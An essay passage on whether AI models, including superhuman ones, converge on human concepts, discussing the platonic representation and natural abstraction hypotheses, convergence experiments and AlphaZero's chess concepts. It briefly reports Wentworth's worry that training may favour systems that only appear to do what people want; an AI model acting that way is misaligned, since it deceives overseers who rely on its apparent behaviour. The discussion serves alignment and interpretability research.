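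One commenter on the essay questions whether the two hypotheses differ. If convergence requires only pressure to predict well and use resources efficiently, the natural abstraction hypothesis is not weakened, because nearly every learner faces those pressures. If convergence requires more, the commenter concedes, the hypothesis is no longer strong enough to be interesting. The theorem can't settle this, because it describes when translation is possible, not which concepts a particular learner will use. To find out, researchers would have to vary designs, goals and training methods far more than today's leading developers do.

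The difference between a natural concept and one that is only convergent matters most to overseers when a system optimises strongly for the concept. The essay's example is Claude Opus 3, an Anthropic model that some people believe has learned a general concept of goodness. If that concept is natural, it should match the human one even in unusual cases. If it is only convergent, the two might agree on everyday questions but differ on the cases an optimiser would seek out. The essay leaves open which is true.

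### The things people value and human values

Goodness may be a harder case than trees. Wentworth distinguishes human values from the things people value, and *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* describes trees, cars and other people as inputs to human values. Two people could share the concept "tree" and still disagree about whether to cut one down. Likewise, a superhuman model could understand everything people care about without having a simple representation of how much they care about each thing.

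Wentworth did not make this distinction in his best-known estimate. In *Alignment By Default*, he gave a 70% chance that a broad class of systems trained to predict, including neural networks, would learn a simple embedding of human values. Values would then correspond to something researchers could identify, such as a direction in the activations. He argued that people have values in roughly the way that trees have branching patterns, so a good summary of people would include their values as one component.

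In a later comment, Wentworth said the 70% was his probability that the hypothesis is true and that the inputs to human values are natural abstractions. By then he had raised it to at least 85%. The original post makes a different claim, because it clearly refers to values themselves. He was less certain that values are a natural abstraction, mainly because they can differ so much between cultures.

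Even in 2020, Wentworth did not expect a simple embedding to be enough. If a model had one, he gave a 10–20% chance that training it on data about what people want would make it act on human values. His main worry was that training would favour systems that only appeared to do what people wanted. He put the chance of the whole route working at about 10% in the short term and perhaps half that in the long term.

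## Whether convergence comes from the world or from human data

Premise 3 of the argument from convergence is that today's models agree because of the structure of the world. The main alternative is that they agree because people gave them similar data and designs.

Huh and colleagues favour the first explanation. They treat reality as a hidden source, Z, of everything models observe. A photograph and its caption are two projections of Z, much as one object can cast shadows on two walls. On this view, a vision model and a language model grow more alike as each recovers more of Z from its own kind of data.

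### Three pressures towards the same solution

Huh and colleagues propose three causes of convergence. The first is the number of tasks a model must do. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for one, so models that can do many tasks have fewer ways to differ. For example, a model that only has to tell day from night could rely on average brightness. If it must also recognise faces and judge distances, that shortcut and most others fail.

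The second cause is capacity. If a best representation exists, a large network is more likely to be able to approximate it. Two small networks may be limited to cruder approximations, which may differ from each other.

Capacity alone would also let large networks fit the same data in many complicated ways. Huh and colleagues argue that the third cause, a bias towards simplicity, prevents this. In their account, training favours simple fits, more strongly in bigger networks, which leaves large models with a small set of simple solutions.

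All three causes push models towards whatever best fits their training data, so Huh and colleagues' argument that models converge on reality depends on the data representing the world well. They suggest that the entire internet and all offline scientific measurements might be enough. They also suggest that the simplest solution could be the true one, if scientists are right that the fundamental laws of nature are simple. But a model trained on a biased sample of the world would face the same three pressures, and could end up with a simple and general account of the sample rather than of the world.

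### From co-occurrence to a shared kernel

Huh and colleagues also show mathematically that, in an idealised world, models trained on different kinds of data end up with the same kernel, the function that measures how similar any two inputs are.

This world consists of separate events, each with a photograph and a sentence that no other event shares. Either one is enough to identify the event, so an observation loses no information about it.

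The argument is about contrastive learners, which learn to judge whether two observations came from nearby moments or from moments picked at random. Suppose waves and surfboards each make up 10% of observations. The pair "wave, surfboard" would then make up 1% of random pairs. If it makes up 4% of nearby pairs, and the learner sees equal numbers of nearby and random pairs, the odds that a "wave, surfboard" pair came from nearby moments are 4 to 1.

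The logarithm of this ratio is the **pointwise mutual information** (PMI) of the two observations:

PMI(a, b) = log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) · P(b)) ]

The wave and the surfboard have a PMI of log 4, or about 1.39. A pair that occurs together as often as chance predicts has a PMI of 0, and a pair that occurs together less often has a negative PMI.

The learner gives each observation a vector, f, and training adjusts the vectors until their dot products match the log odds. The match could be off by an amount that depends on one of the two observations. But swapping a and b changes neither the dot product nor the PMI, so the offset has to be a constant, c:

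f(a) · f(b) = PMI(a, b) + c

Vectors that satisfy this equation exactly exist only if the world is smooth enough, which Huh and colleagues consider a mild condition.

Photographs and sentences represent events differently but record them at the same frequencies. If waves and surfboards make up 4% of nearby pairs of events, their photographs make up 4% of nearby pairs of photographs, and their sentences 4% of nearby pairs of sentences. The learner that sees photographs and the learner that reads sentences therefore approach the same PMI values, and so the same kernel apart from a constant, although neither has seen the other's data.

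Huh and colleagues illustrate this with colours. They calculated which colours occur near each other in photographs, and compared the result with colour representations from language models trained on text. Both roughly matched the way people perceive differences between colours, as the argument predicts. However, people wrote the text and took the photographs, with cameras designed for human eyes, so the match doesn't show whether the world or its human observers produced it.

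### Where the derivation stops

Real observations do lose information. Suppose huskies appear with snow three times as often as chance predicts, and poodles exactly as often as chance predicts. A model trained on photographs can give huskies a PMI with snow of log 3 (about 1.10) and poodles a PMI of 0. If captions call both animals "dog", and the two breeds are equally common, the captions record only that dogs appear with snow twice as often as chance predicts. A model trained on those captions gives both breeds a PMI of log 2 (about 0.69), and more training on the same captions would not remove the difference between the two models.

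Huh and colleagues concede this. They suggest that two models can agree only up to a limit set by the information their inputs share and by each model's capacity. Their exceptions for abstract ideas and narrow systems also apply to the derivation.

Even if no information is lost, the derivation does not establish premise 3. PMI depends on how often events occur together in the data. People photograph weddings far more often than empty car parks, so a model trained on their photographs learns how often people photograph each thing. Huh and colleagues allow an "event" to be any variable that indexes observations, even one with no physical meaning. The derivation shows that two learners will agree if they sample the same events with the same frequencies, even if human choices set those frequencies.

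Finally, Huh and colleagues acknowledge that the choices of people who build models could produce human-like representations even if other kinds of intelligence are possible. Researchers often want systems that reason and perform like humans, and they tend to pick designs that run well on the chips they already have.

### The shared-data explanation

Critics of the platonic hypothesis think human influence is the more likely explanation for convergence. People often photograph and write about the same things, because those things interest them. A vision model learns about cars from people's photographs of them, and a language model learns about cars from what people wrote while buying, driving and repairing them. Both models can learn the structure common to the photographs and the text without discovering anything that a learner with no interest in cars would need.

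Humans influence training data even before anyone selects it. An ordinary camera records the narrow band of light that people can see, and a microphone records roughly the sounds that people can hear. Most training data also describes things about the size of chairs, dogs and streets, because people live among things of that size. When developers select data, they repeatedly draw on the same sources, including Wikipedia and Common Crawl, a vast archive of web pages.

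Critics accept that models are converging, but think they are converging on the human-scale world as people record it. They expect a model trained only on quantum simulations, or only on data about the large-scale structure of the universe, to form concepts that may have no counterpart in ordinary photographs.

### Convergent realism and the gaps between physical theories

The platonic hypothesis resembles convergent realism, a position in the philosophy of science that Huh and colleagues mention. Convergent realists hold that the world exists independently of our minds, that successful theories are approximately true, and that science moves closer to the truth over time. Critics argue that the hypothesis inherits this position's problems. For example, Newton's theory of motion was extremely successful, but Einstein's theory replaced it. In Newton's theory, an object's mass is the same for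 every observer, whereas physicists who still speak of "relativistic mass" mean a quantity that depends on the object's speed relative to the observer.

Realists can reply that the old and new concepts agree closely at everyday speeds. An engineer can still design a bridge using Newton's concept of mass. A superhuman model's concepts might similarly match ours in familiar cases even if they differed elsewhere.

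A second criticism starts from cases where an older physical theory does not emerge smoothly from a newer one. For example, the theory of light as waves does not turn smoothly into the theory of light as straight rays as the wavelength shrinks towards zero. At the bright curve that sunlight makes inside a cup, many rays bunch together, and the ray theory predicts infinite brightness. The wave theory predicts a finite brightness, with fine fringes arranged around the curve where the rays meet. The philosopher Robert Batterman argues that explaining such patterns takes ideas from the borderland between the two theories, which neither supplies by itself.

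Critics conclude that physics may be a patchwork of theories, each with its own concepts for its own scale. If so, training on data from every scale might never produce a unified representation. A model that had mastered one scale would also be unable to move smoothly from its concepts to those of another.

This is a good reason to doubt that all models will arrive at one unified picture of reality, but a weaker reason to doubt that they will share concepts with people, because different learners could converge on the same patchwork. Physicists who understand light as a wave still use rays to design lenses because rays make the calculation easier. A superhuman model might similarly keep the concept of a chair for dealing with furniture, whatever concepts it used for particles.

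Critics also question temperature, Wentworth and Lorell's standard example of a natural latent. Molecules in a gas and light in a hot oven both have a temperature, but they share no microscopic property that could be identified with it. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem doesn't require one, since mediation and redundancy concern only what can be inferred about some parts of a system from others. The criticism is stronger against the claim that physics alone determines which summaries matter. To define entropy, for example, physicists have to decide which microscopic differences to ignore.

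Defenders of convergence can also argue that the problem is narrow data. A model trained on photographs, satellite images, medical scans and protein structures together might learn something much less tied to the human point of view. Critics answer that people still built the instruments and decided where to point them, which is true, but people do not decide what the instruments will show. Physicists designed the Large Hadron Collider partly to look for the Higgs boson, and they might not have found it. Scientific data therefore contains information that nobody put there, although different learners might still describe it with different concepts.

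### Why today's agreement settles so little

Both explanations predict that models trained on human photographs and text will agree, so finding that they do agree is weak evidence for either. A calculation with invented numbers shows how weak. Suppose someone starts out thinking that the two explanations are equally likely. They think there was a 0.9 probability of seeing today's convergence if the world is the cause, and a 0.8 probability if human data is. Bayes' rule says how to update the odds:

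new odds = old odds × P(result if world) / P(result if human data)

The odds go from 1 to 0.9/0.8 = 1.125, so the probability that the world is the cause rises from 50% to only 53%.

Now suppose that models trained on data with no human source also converge with today's models. This result might have a probability of 0.8 if the world is the cause of convergence, but only 0.2 if human data is. The odds that the world is the cause would then rise by a factor of 4 to 4.5, a probability of 82%. If the models failed to converge, the odds would instead fall to about 0.28, a probability of 22%. Both causes could contribute, and nobody knows the true likelihoods, but the calculation shows why we could learn more from one good experiment with different data than from many further comparisons of models trained on the web.

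### Changing the data and the task

Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, trained pairs of small networks with the same design and varied how many training examples the two had in common. Pairs that shared more examples had more similar representations, as measured by centred kernel alignment (CKA), for both image classifiers and small language models. The trend was less consistent for a small network that learned to reconstruct images.

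Another experiment varied the task and kept the data fixed. Both networks were trained on the same pictures of coloured shapes and digits. The tasks ranged from one network naming the shape and the other the digit, to both identifying the shape, digit and colour together. Similarity between the networks rose as their tasks became more alike.

The first experiment supports the critics, because shared data did make networks more similar. The second supports Huh and colleagues' view that a model's task shapes its representation, although people choose most models' tasks as well as their data. Neither experiment shows how much agreement would remain without a common human source, because even the pairs with no examples in common used examples from the same collection.

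### Models of molecules and materials

Data about atoms is a better test because it is much further from everyday human life than photographs are. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared 59 models, most of them built to study molecules, materials or proteins. Some read a molecule as a line of text, such as "CCO" for ethanol. Others take the positions of its atoms in space and predict its energy and the forces on each atom.

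For small molecules, these two types of model were more similar to each other than any language and vision models in earlier work. This fits the derivation from co-occurrence, because the small molecules were near their most stable shapes, so the line of text carried almost as much relevant information as the positions of the atoms. The agreement between models of protein sequences and models of protein structures was nearly twice as strong as the best result for small molecules.

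Edamadaka and colleagues also found that models became more like the best-performing one, Meta's UMA Medium, as they got better at predicting the energy of materials. The agreement among models of small molecules didn't depend much on whether the measure was local or global, unlike some of the results for vision and language.

Shared data could explain part of this trend. UMA Medium was trained on the OMat24 collection, and the researchers tested the models on materials from the same collection. Other models trained on OMat24 would probably both predict these materials' energies well and resemble UMA Medium. Models that shared only training data were consistently more alike than models that shared only a design.

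The results were very different for inputs unlike the training data. When Edamadaka and colleagues tested the models on large, complex molecules from another collection, nearly all the models trained on materials performed poorly. Yet by global measures, their representations were even more alike than before. They had collapsed into similar representations that left out important information about the molecules, and the remaining differences depended mainly on the models' designs. A high similarity score can therefore mean that models all lack the same information. Edamadaka and colleagues conclude that today's models are still limited by their training data and do not yet encode a truly universal structure.

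Usama and Chang found a related pattern in language models. The models' representations were more similar on problems that most models failed (average CKA 0.897) than on problems that most solved (0.830). A measure based on nearest neighbours also gave a higher score for the hard problems. One would expect the opposite if models agreed because they had all learned the truth. Mathematics was an exception, with a CKA of 0.89 on easy problems and 0.76 on hard ones. Usama and Chang had not predicted this, but they suggest that arithmetic has few correct methods, so successful models have to work in similar ways.

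### Models that predict what happens next

A world model predicts how an environment will change, for example after a robot pushes an object. If the world's structure drives convergence, models that predict the same environment should become more alike as they learn. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (Li, Ma et al., 2026) tested this in five simulated tasks, including navigating a maze and moving a rope.

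Each of Li, Ma and colleagues' world models had two parts. A pretrained image network, kept fixed, turned each frame into a set of vectors, and a predictor network learned to forecast the vectors for the next frame. The predictors all had the same design, but were paired with different image networks. The researchers compared the predictors' nearest neighbours with those of one that planned especially well, which was built on the small version of DINOv2.

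Two predictors with quite different image networks grew more like this reference in most tasks over ten rounds of training. One network had learned to match pictures with text, and the other to fill in missing parts of pictures. Similarity usually fell at the start of training and then often recovered without the predictors becoming more like their own image networks, so they did not simply inherit the similarity of those networks. Training for longer did not steadily increase similarity further.

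The researchers also stitched the first half of one predictor to the second half of another. In the maze task, a stitched DINOv2 and text-matching predictor succeeded 90% of the time, compared with 100% for each original. In a harder task with a wall, it succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 90% and 86% for the originals.

The exception was a predictor that used ResNet, an older type of image network, and it stayed unlike the others throughout. It planned poorly in some tasks, which might explain the difference there, but in the maze it succeeded 76% of the time, slightly more often than predictors built on larger versions of DINOv2. So it did that task about as well as they did while representing it differently. All the other image networks were transformers, the type of network that most language models use, so their shared design seems to be part of why they agreed.

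The experiment also doesn't fully separate the effect of the world from the effect of human data. The simulations supplied new data about motion, but the image networks had already learned from ordinary pictures.

### Kepler's orbits and Newton's forces

The experiments so far compared models with one another. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model had found a law that physicists already knew. A transformer trained on simulated planets orbiting a sun learned to predict their positions accurately, even in solar systems it had not seen.

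Accurate predictions don't require Newton's law. In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler predicted the planets' positions very precisely by describing their paths as ellipses. Newton later explained the ellipses with a force between any two masses, m₁ and m₂, at a distance r from each other:

F = G · m₁ · m₂ / r²

G is a constant. This law also applies to problems that Kepler's ellipses don't cover, such as a falling apple.

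To test whether their model had made the same step, Vafa and colleagues trained it further on a small set of correct forces. A model that already represented the planets as Newton did should need few examples to predict the rest, but this one predicted them badly. When the researchers searched for a formula that fitted its predictions, they got a nonsensical law, and a different one for different samples of solar systems.

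Models trained on the board game Othello showed a similar weakness. Two different boards can allow the same next moves, and the models tended to treat such boards alike. Their training task only required identifying legal moves, so tracking the whole board was largely unnecessary.

The model's design was part of the problem in the orbit experiment. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Kepler to Newton* that the original model divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave every bin a random starting vector, so neighbouring positions began no more related than distant ones. Training only partly fixed this, and the model represented a circular orbit as four blurred clusters. A model with such a poor map of positions cannot measure distances well, so it cannot calculate a force that depends on distance.

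Liu and colleagues replaced the bins with continuous coordinates and added noise during training, which made the model less sensitive to its own small errors. What the model learned then depended on how many past positions it was given. With a long record, it fitted an ellipse to the planet's path, as Kepler had, but with only the most recent positions, it represented forces, as Newton had.

This is a problem for premise 3, because both models learned from the same kind of orbits and both descriptions are correct. The world ruled out many wrong descriptions, but the length of the record, which the researchers chose, determined which of these two each model learned. People understand both descriptions, so an overseer could in principle work with either model, but anyone who expected to find forces in the Keplerian model would be looking for a concept it didn't need.

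Huh and colleagues could reply that these are narrow systems. A model that also had to predict tides, falling apples and rocket flight would gain far more from Newton's forces than from Kepler's ellipses, so having to perform many tasks might lead different designs to the same law. That prediction is reasonable, and one could test it by adding such tasks while varying the length of the record.

### The people behind scientific data

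Scientific data is less tied to everyday life than photographs are, but people still decide what to measure and how. The energies in the materials datasets come from density functional theory, an approximate way to calculate how electrons behave. Nearly all the materials models that Edamadaka and colleagues compared were trained on data calculated with versions of a single approximation, PBE. Where PBE is wrong, these models may reproduce the same errors.

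The MACE-OFF models predicted the energies of small molecules well, but their representations differed from those of the other strong models. Edamadaka and colleagues think MACE-OFF learned a representation that works only for a narrow range of molecules, and they note that another model did substantially better on a broader test. But MACE-OFF was also trained on a different dataset, whose energies were calculated with a different approximation. These human choices could explain some of the difference.

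For these reasons, the results on molecules and materials should count for less in the calculation than the ideal experiment would. Someone who gave these results a probability of 0.8 if the world causes convergence, and 0.6 if shared data and methods do, would raise their probability that the world is the cause from 53% to 60%. The simulated orbits and mazes depend on human choices at least as much, because people wrote the programs that produced them. Systems that learn a game by playing against themselves come closer to the ideal because they need no examples of human play, although people still wrote the rules.

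## Human concepts and new concepts in AlphaZero

AlphaZero became better at chess than any person without seeing a human game, so any human concepts in its network must come from something other than human examples. This makes AlphaZero a good test of premise 3. It also tests premise 4, because human concepts might fade as a system becomes superhuman.

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search. The network takes in the current board and the seven before it, and processes them through 20 layers of 16,384 activations each. It produces a probability for every possible move and an estimate of who will win. The search uses these outputs to explore the most promising lines of play before AlphaZero moves. Starting from random weights, AlphaZero trained by playing itself, running 800 simulations for each move. The network learned to predict which moves the search favoured and how the games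 ended. As the network improved, the search improved too, which produced better games to learn from.

### Probes for human chess concepts

*Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) was the first large study of what the network had learned. It tested about 200 human concepts, each a function that a computer could calculate for any position. Some were simple facts, such as whether a player still has both bishops, and others were scores for qualities like king safety. The researchers took 93 of the concepts from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine, and wrote 116 themselves.

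They trained a separate probe for each concept, at each layer and at many points in training, using up to 100,000 positions from human games. For concepts with a numerical score, the probe's weights w and constant b minimised

average of (w · z + b − c)² + λ‖w‖₁

Here z is the layer's activations, c is the concept's true value, and ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. The term with λ penalises large weights and pushes most of them to zero, so the probe has to read the concept from a small share of the activations and is less able to compute it itself. (The full formula also has a small penalty on b.)

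Probes predicted Stockfish's overall evaluation of a position well. Their accuracy was very low early in training, but after 64,000 of the million training steps, a probe at layer 10 explained more than 75% of the evaluation's variation in new positions (r² > 0.75). Probes also accurately predicted whether a player could capture the opponent's queen and whether the opponent was threatening checkmate in one move. To represent a threat of checkmate, the network has to compute something about the opponent's next move, and probe accuracy for this concept rose steadily from layer to layer.

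Most of the concepts that the probes detected poorly involved pawns. Even the best score for the number of pawns on the same colour of square as a player's bishop was low, and a few concepts stayed near zero throughout. AlphaZero may still have these concepts. There are usually more pawns than other pieces, so information about pawns may be spread over more activations than a sparse probe can use.

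Even the concepts that probes predicted well did not match perfectly. McGrath and colleagues looked at the positions where the probe for Stockfish's evaluation was most wrong. In all 12 of those where the probe rated White's position much more highly than Stockfish did, White could take Black's queen. Stockfish's formula can ignore a capture that is about to happen because its search follows exchanges of pieces to the end. AlphaZero's search may stop halfway through an exchange, so its network has to look ahead a little. The probe had therefore probably picked up real information that Stockfish's labels left out.

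The researchers also used human concepts to predict the network's estimate of who would win. When they used only the difference in the number of each kind of piece, the weights settled near the values beginners learn, such as three pawns for a knight and five for a rook. The total value of the pieces, known as material, began to predict the estimate after about 16,000 training steps. King safety, threats and mobility began to predict it from about 32,000 steps.

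Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and co-author of the paper, compared games between snapshots of AlphaZero before seeing the other results and noticed a similar order. The 32,000-step version handled material better than the 16,000-step version, and the 64,000-step version was better at king safety. All of this evidence is correlational, so it shows that concepts can be read from the network, but not that the network uses them.

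### Where human concepts become harder to read

Most human concepts did not become less readable as AlphaZero improved, which is evidence against the idea that superhuman ability makes them obsolete. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022), the journal version of the study, reports that the typical concept becomes readable from about 32,000 training steps. Its score rises over the early layers and levels off after about layer 10.

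Stockfish's scores for threats, material and imbalance (which compares the two sides' mix of pieces) were important exceptions. In the trained network, they were easiest to read in an early layer and much harder to read in later ones. For material, the drop in later layers appeared only after about 100,000 training steps. The match between Stockfish's threat score and AlphaZero's activations first rose and then fell as AlphaZero became stronger.

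Later layers may have used this information and then discarded it, or stored it in a form that a linear probe can't read. Another possible explanation is that AlphaZero came to value threats and material differently from Stockfish. The results for material fit this explanation. Stockfish's material score, which adjusts the value of each piece to the position, became harder to read in deeper layers, while a simpler score that compares the two sides' totals using standard piece values became easier to read.

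Probes also can't show how much of the network can be explained by human concepts. McGrath and colleagues looked for structure without choosing concepts in advance by breaking each layer's activations into 36 components. Some had a clear meaning, such as the number of opposing pieces that could move to each square, but most of those in later layers remained unexplained. AlphaZero therefore has many human concepts and may also have many others.

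### Repeated training and the history of openings

The researchers repeated the probing on a second training run, started from different random weights, and found the same concepts at similar layers and points in training. AlphaZero's openings were less consistent. In the Ruy Lopez, a common opening, Black has two popular third moves that experts consider about equally good. Two training runs gave one of them, the Berlin Defence, probabilities of 93% and 89%. Two other runs gave the alternative, a pawn move, 89% and 86%. It seems that the same concepts recurred because they are useful in chess, and that the choice between similarly good moves depended on chance.

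AlphaZero also reached its openings by a different route from people. In recorded games from before 1800, White nearly always began by moving the king's pawn two squares, and players adopted other first moves over the following centuries. AlphaZero started by giving all 20 possible first moves the same probability, then narrowed them down. McGrath and colleagues measured the variety of first moves by their entropy, in bits:

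H = −Σ p log₂ p

where p is the probability of each move. Twenty equally likely moves have an entropy of 4.32 bits. Three runs of AlphaZero ended between 2.76 and 3.02 bits. Human play went the other way, from 0.33 bits before 1800 to 1.87 at the end of the twentieth century. AlphaZero's figures are partly high because its training deliberately added random moves, but the direction of change is still the opposite of the human one.

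People long thought the Berlin Defence slightly worse for Black, until Kramnik championed it at the top level, whereas the runs of AlphaZero that favoured it did so soon after they had mastered the basics. Despite such different histories, people and AlphaZero could still arrive at many of the same concepts, as one would expect if the concepts depend mainly on the game.

### Searching for concepts that people lack

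A probe can only test for a concept that somebody has already defined. Schut and colleagues instead looked for concepts that AlphaZero has and people lack (M − H). They generated 1,308 self-play games and selected 3,974 positions where the final AlphaZero and an earlier, clearly weaker version chose different moves. The difference was probably due to something AlphaZero learned late in training.

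In each position, AlphaZero's search chooses one line of play and rejects others. Schut and colleagues assumed that a concept explains the choice, and that the concept is a direction v in the activations of some layer. They looked for the direction that solves

minimise ‖v‖₁, subject to v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t

where z⁺ₜ is the activations at step t of the chosen line, and z⁻ₜ is those of a rejected line. Suppose a network has three activations, which are (2, 5, 1) in the chosen line and (2, 3, 4) in the rejected one. The direction (0, 1, 0) gives the chosen line a score of 5 and the rejected line 3, so it separates them using a single activation. (A direction of all zeros also satisfies the inequality, but it is useless as a concept.)

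Many directions could separate one pair of lines by coincidence, so the researchers compared the chosen line with several rejected ones that branched off at different steps. They also reversed the inequality to find concepts that AlphaZero's plans avoid, such as losing a piece.

The researchers checked the method on concepts that people had already labelled. At layer 19, the inequality held in 99% of new cases for the presence of particular pieces, 92% for strategic themes and 76% for Stockfish's concepts. Moving the activations along a strategic theme's direction also helped the network solve puzzles on that theme, so the network probably used those directions to choose moves. This test covered only known themes, so it is not evidence that the network uses the new concepts.

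### What the filters remove

The method produced many directions, including some for familiar concepts and some that applied to only one position, so Schut and colleagues filtered them twice.

To pass the first filter, a concept had to be teachable to another network. The researchers collected positions that exemplified each concept. The student was an earlier snapshot of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on the best move in fewer than 20% of these positions. The researchers trained it to copy AlphaZero's move probabilities on some of the positions, then tested it on the rest. A student trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games also improved, but significantly less.

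This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates, and those that passed were useful in more than one position. But the student had the same design as its teacher and had already been through part of the same training, so its success doesn't show that people could learn the concept. The filter also doesn't show that people can't learn 97.6% of AlphaZero's concepts, because a candidate could fail if it was meaningless or if earlier snapshots already had the concept.

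The second filter was for novelty. The researchers first checked whether AlphaZero's games contained anything that human games lacked. They ran 17,184 positions from each set of games through AlphaZero's network and calculated the rank of the activations, which is the number of independent directions they cover. For example, if one of three activations always equals the sum of the other two, the rank is 2.

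At layer 19, the last before the network splits to produce its two outputs, the rank was 8,269 for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for human games, a difference of about 5%. In the journal version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues argue that more varied positions do not explain the difference, because the raw boards from AlphaZero's games had a slightly lower rank than those from human games (728 compared with 730).

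They then tried to reconstruct each concept from k directions taken from each set of games:

novelty = error using human games − error using AlphaZero's games

A concept passed the second filter if its novelty was positive for every k tested. This filter removed 27.1% of the concepts that had passed the first. Of 1,000 original candidates, about 24 would pass the first filter and 17 or 18 would pass both.

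A positive score means the directions in AlphaZero's games express the concept better than those in human games. It doesn't mean the concept is new to people, who may understand ideas they rarely play. The comparison also uses a network trained only on AlphaZero's games, and this network may represent such games in more detail than human games. One concept that passed both filters included a bishop move that provokes a weakening pawn move. Schut and colleagues say this kind of provocation already occurs in human play. They thought the potentially new part was the queen sacrifice it made possible later.

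### Teaching four grandmasters

Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, all top grandmasters, took part in the human test. Each studied three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept. They spent two hours solving the puzzles unaided, one hour studying AlphaZero's preferred lines of play for the same puzzles, and two hours solving new puzzles on the same concepts. The paper gives each score as a percentage without naming the player, and the number of puzzles solved can be calculated from it.

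| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% (0 of 12) | 42% (5 of 12) |
| 2 | 33% (4 of 12) | 58% (7 of 12) |
| 3 | 25% (3 of 12) | 42% (5 of 12) |
| 4 | 38% (6 of 16) | 44% (7 of 16) |

All four grandmasters improved, and their combined score rose from 13 of 52 to 24 of 52. However, the fourth improved by only one puzzle, and Schut and colleagues describe no control group. Without one, it is hard to tell whether the players learned particular concepts, became used to the puzzles, or picked up AlphaZero's general style. The second set of puzzles could also have been easier, and the researchers acknowledge that difficulty may have varied. The comparison with random positions addressed some of these problems for the student networks, but the grandmaster study had no similar comparison.

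The players' comments are some evidence that they understood the ideas. In the puzzle with the provocative bishop move, one grandmaster had moved the bishop directly to its final square. AlphaZero first put the bishop where Black would attack it with a pawn, then retreated it to the same square. The pawn's advance left Black's king more exposed. After seeing AlphaZero's solution, the grandmaster called the move "clever" and explained what the pawn's advance had achieved. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles on the concept before the lesson and two of four new ones after it.

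Another concept involved giving up material to gain space. One grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle for this concept before the lesson, but missed AlphaZero's move in a new puzzle afterwards. The researchers concluded that this player had probably not learned the concept. The scores may understate learning, because players sometimes mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose a different one.

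Even a clear improvement would not show that humans can label these concepts. The grandmasters had to find good moves, and a strong player can sometimes do that by calculation without having the concept. Nobody asked them to sort new positions by whether the concept was present, as an overseer would need to. In the journal version, Schut and colleagues say the concepts are difficult to label without oversimplifying them, and describe one as roughly "dynamic piece maneuvers that span the chess board". That difficulty alone would not stop people from sorting examples by concept.

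The results also come from concepts that a network had already been able to learn and puzzles that the researchers had selected for quality. They support the claim that people can learn some of AlphaZero's unfamiliar ideas, but cannot show what share. The four students were among the best players in the world, and most overseers will not have comparable expertise in the work they check.

### How far the chess results extend

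AlphaZero is better evidence for premise 3 than the models of molecules and planets, because it developed concepts such as king safety and mobility without being given examples of good play. However, people invented the board and the rules, and some of the concepts follow almost directly from them. For example, any competent player needs to know whether the king is in check. The researchers also laid out the network's layers like a chessboard, which makes it easier for the network to represent what is happening on each square.

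AlphaZero and human players also have nearly the same goal, and chess gives them the same surroundings. Harwood objected to natural abstractions by arguing that learners share concepts only when they have similar surroundings, goals and limits. The agreement between AlphaZero and humans is therefore consistent with both his view and Wentworth's. But they share many concepts despite a large difference in computing power, which counts somewhat against Harwood.

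For premise 4, the results suggest that a superhuman system can have human concepts but use them differently. Schut and colleagues think AlphaZero differs from people mainly in when it treats a concept as relevant. Human players learn rules of thumb, such as bringing the king to safety early, which can stop them from considering other plans. AlphaZero often gives less weight to material and more to space and active pieces. An overseer who could read all these concepts might still not know why AlphaZero preferred one move to another. The search makes this harder, because AlphaZero's superhuman play depends on it and the probes examined only the network.

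One puzzle suggests that AlphaZero may lack a human concept. In a position where best play leads to a draw, AlphaZero forced the draw immediately. A grandmaster called this the worst practical choice, because other moves carried no risk and gave the opponent a chance to go wrong. AlphaZero trained only against itself, so it had little opportunity to learn what people find difficult. Many of the concepts that overseers need, such as whether an answer would mislead its reader, also depend on human limitations. Language models can learn about those limitations from human text, but a system that learned mainly by self-play might never represent them, even if it shared many concepts with people about the task itself.

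## Likeness to humans as models pass human performance

AlphaZero kept most of the human chess concepts that researchers probed for, but it is one system playing one game, and premise 4 is about capable models in general. Models have already surpassed human performance in several areas, so researchers can check whether they became more or less like people as their performance passed the human level.

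### A curve from confused concepts to alien ones

*Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, a 2019 post by the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger, describes how Olah expected interpretability to change as models grow more capable. Very simple models, such as a linear regression, are easy to understand. Somewhat stronger ones are confusing because they lack the capacity to express the concepts they need and rely on rough substitutes. As capacity grows, the concepts become clearer. Olah had found InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014, easier to interpret than the older AlexNet. He expected the trend to continue until about human level, after which models would move to concepts that are still crisp but "quite alien".

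Hubinger warned that this was his own interpretation of Olah's views, but Olah commented on the post that it was fairly accurate. Another commenter asked where AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself Go, would fall on the curve. Olah said he could only speculate, but thought it must have abstractions that human players lack. He hoped that people could still learn them with effort, and expected the effort to increase as models moved further past human level. On this view, people could learn a model's new concepts at first, but doing so would gradually come to take too much effort. Hubinger thought overseers with help from AI systems might keep up for longer.

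There was little evidence for the curve. The rise was based mainly on experience with image classifiers, and the fall was a guess. In a later review of the post, Daniel Filan pointed out that classifiers might only appear to use near-human concepts, since nobody knew in detail how they computed those concepts. When researchers searched widely for images that strongly activated a single neuron, they often got bizarre, unrecognizable pictures. Filan also noted that understandable concepts can be hard to recover. People easily understand each other's concepts, yet neuroscientists cannot read all of them from the wiring of a brain.

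### Whether models have to pass through human concepts

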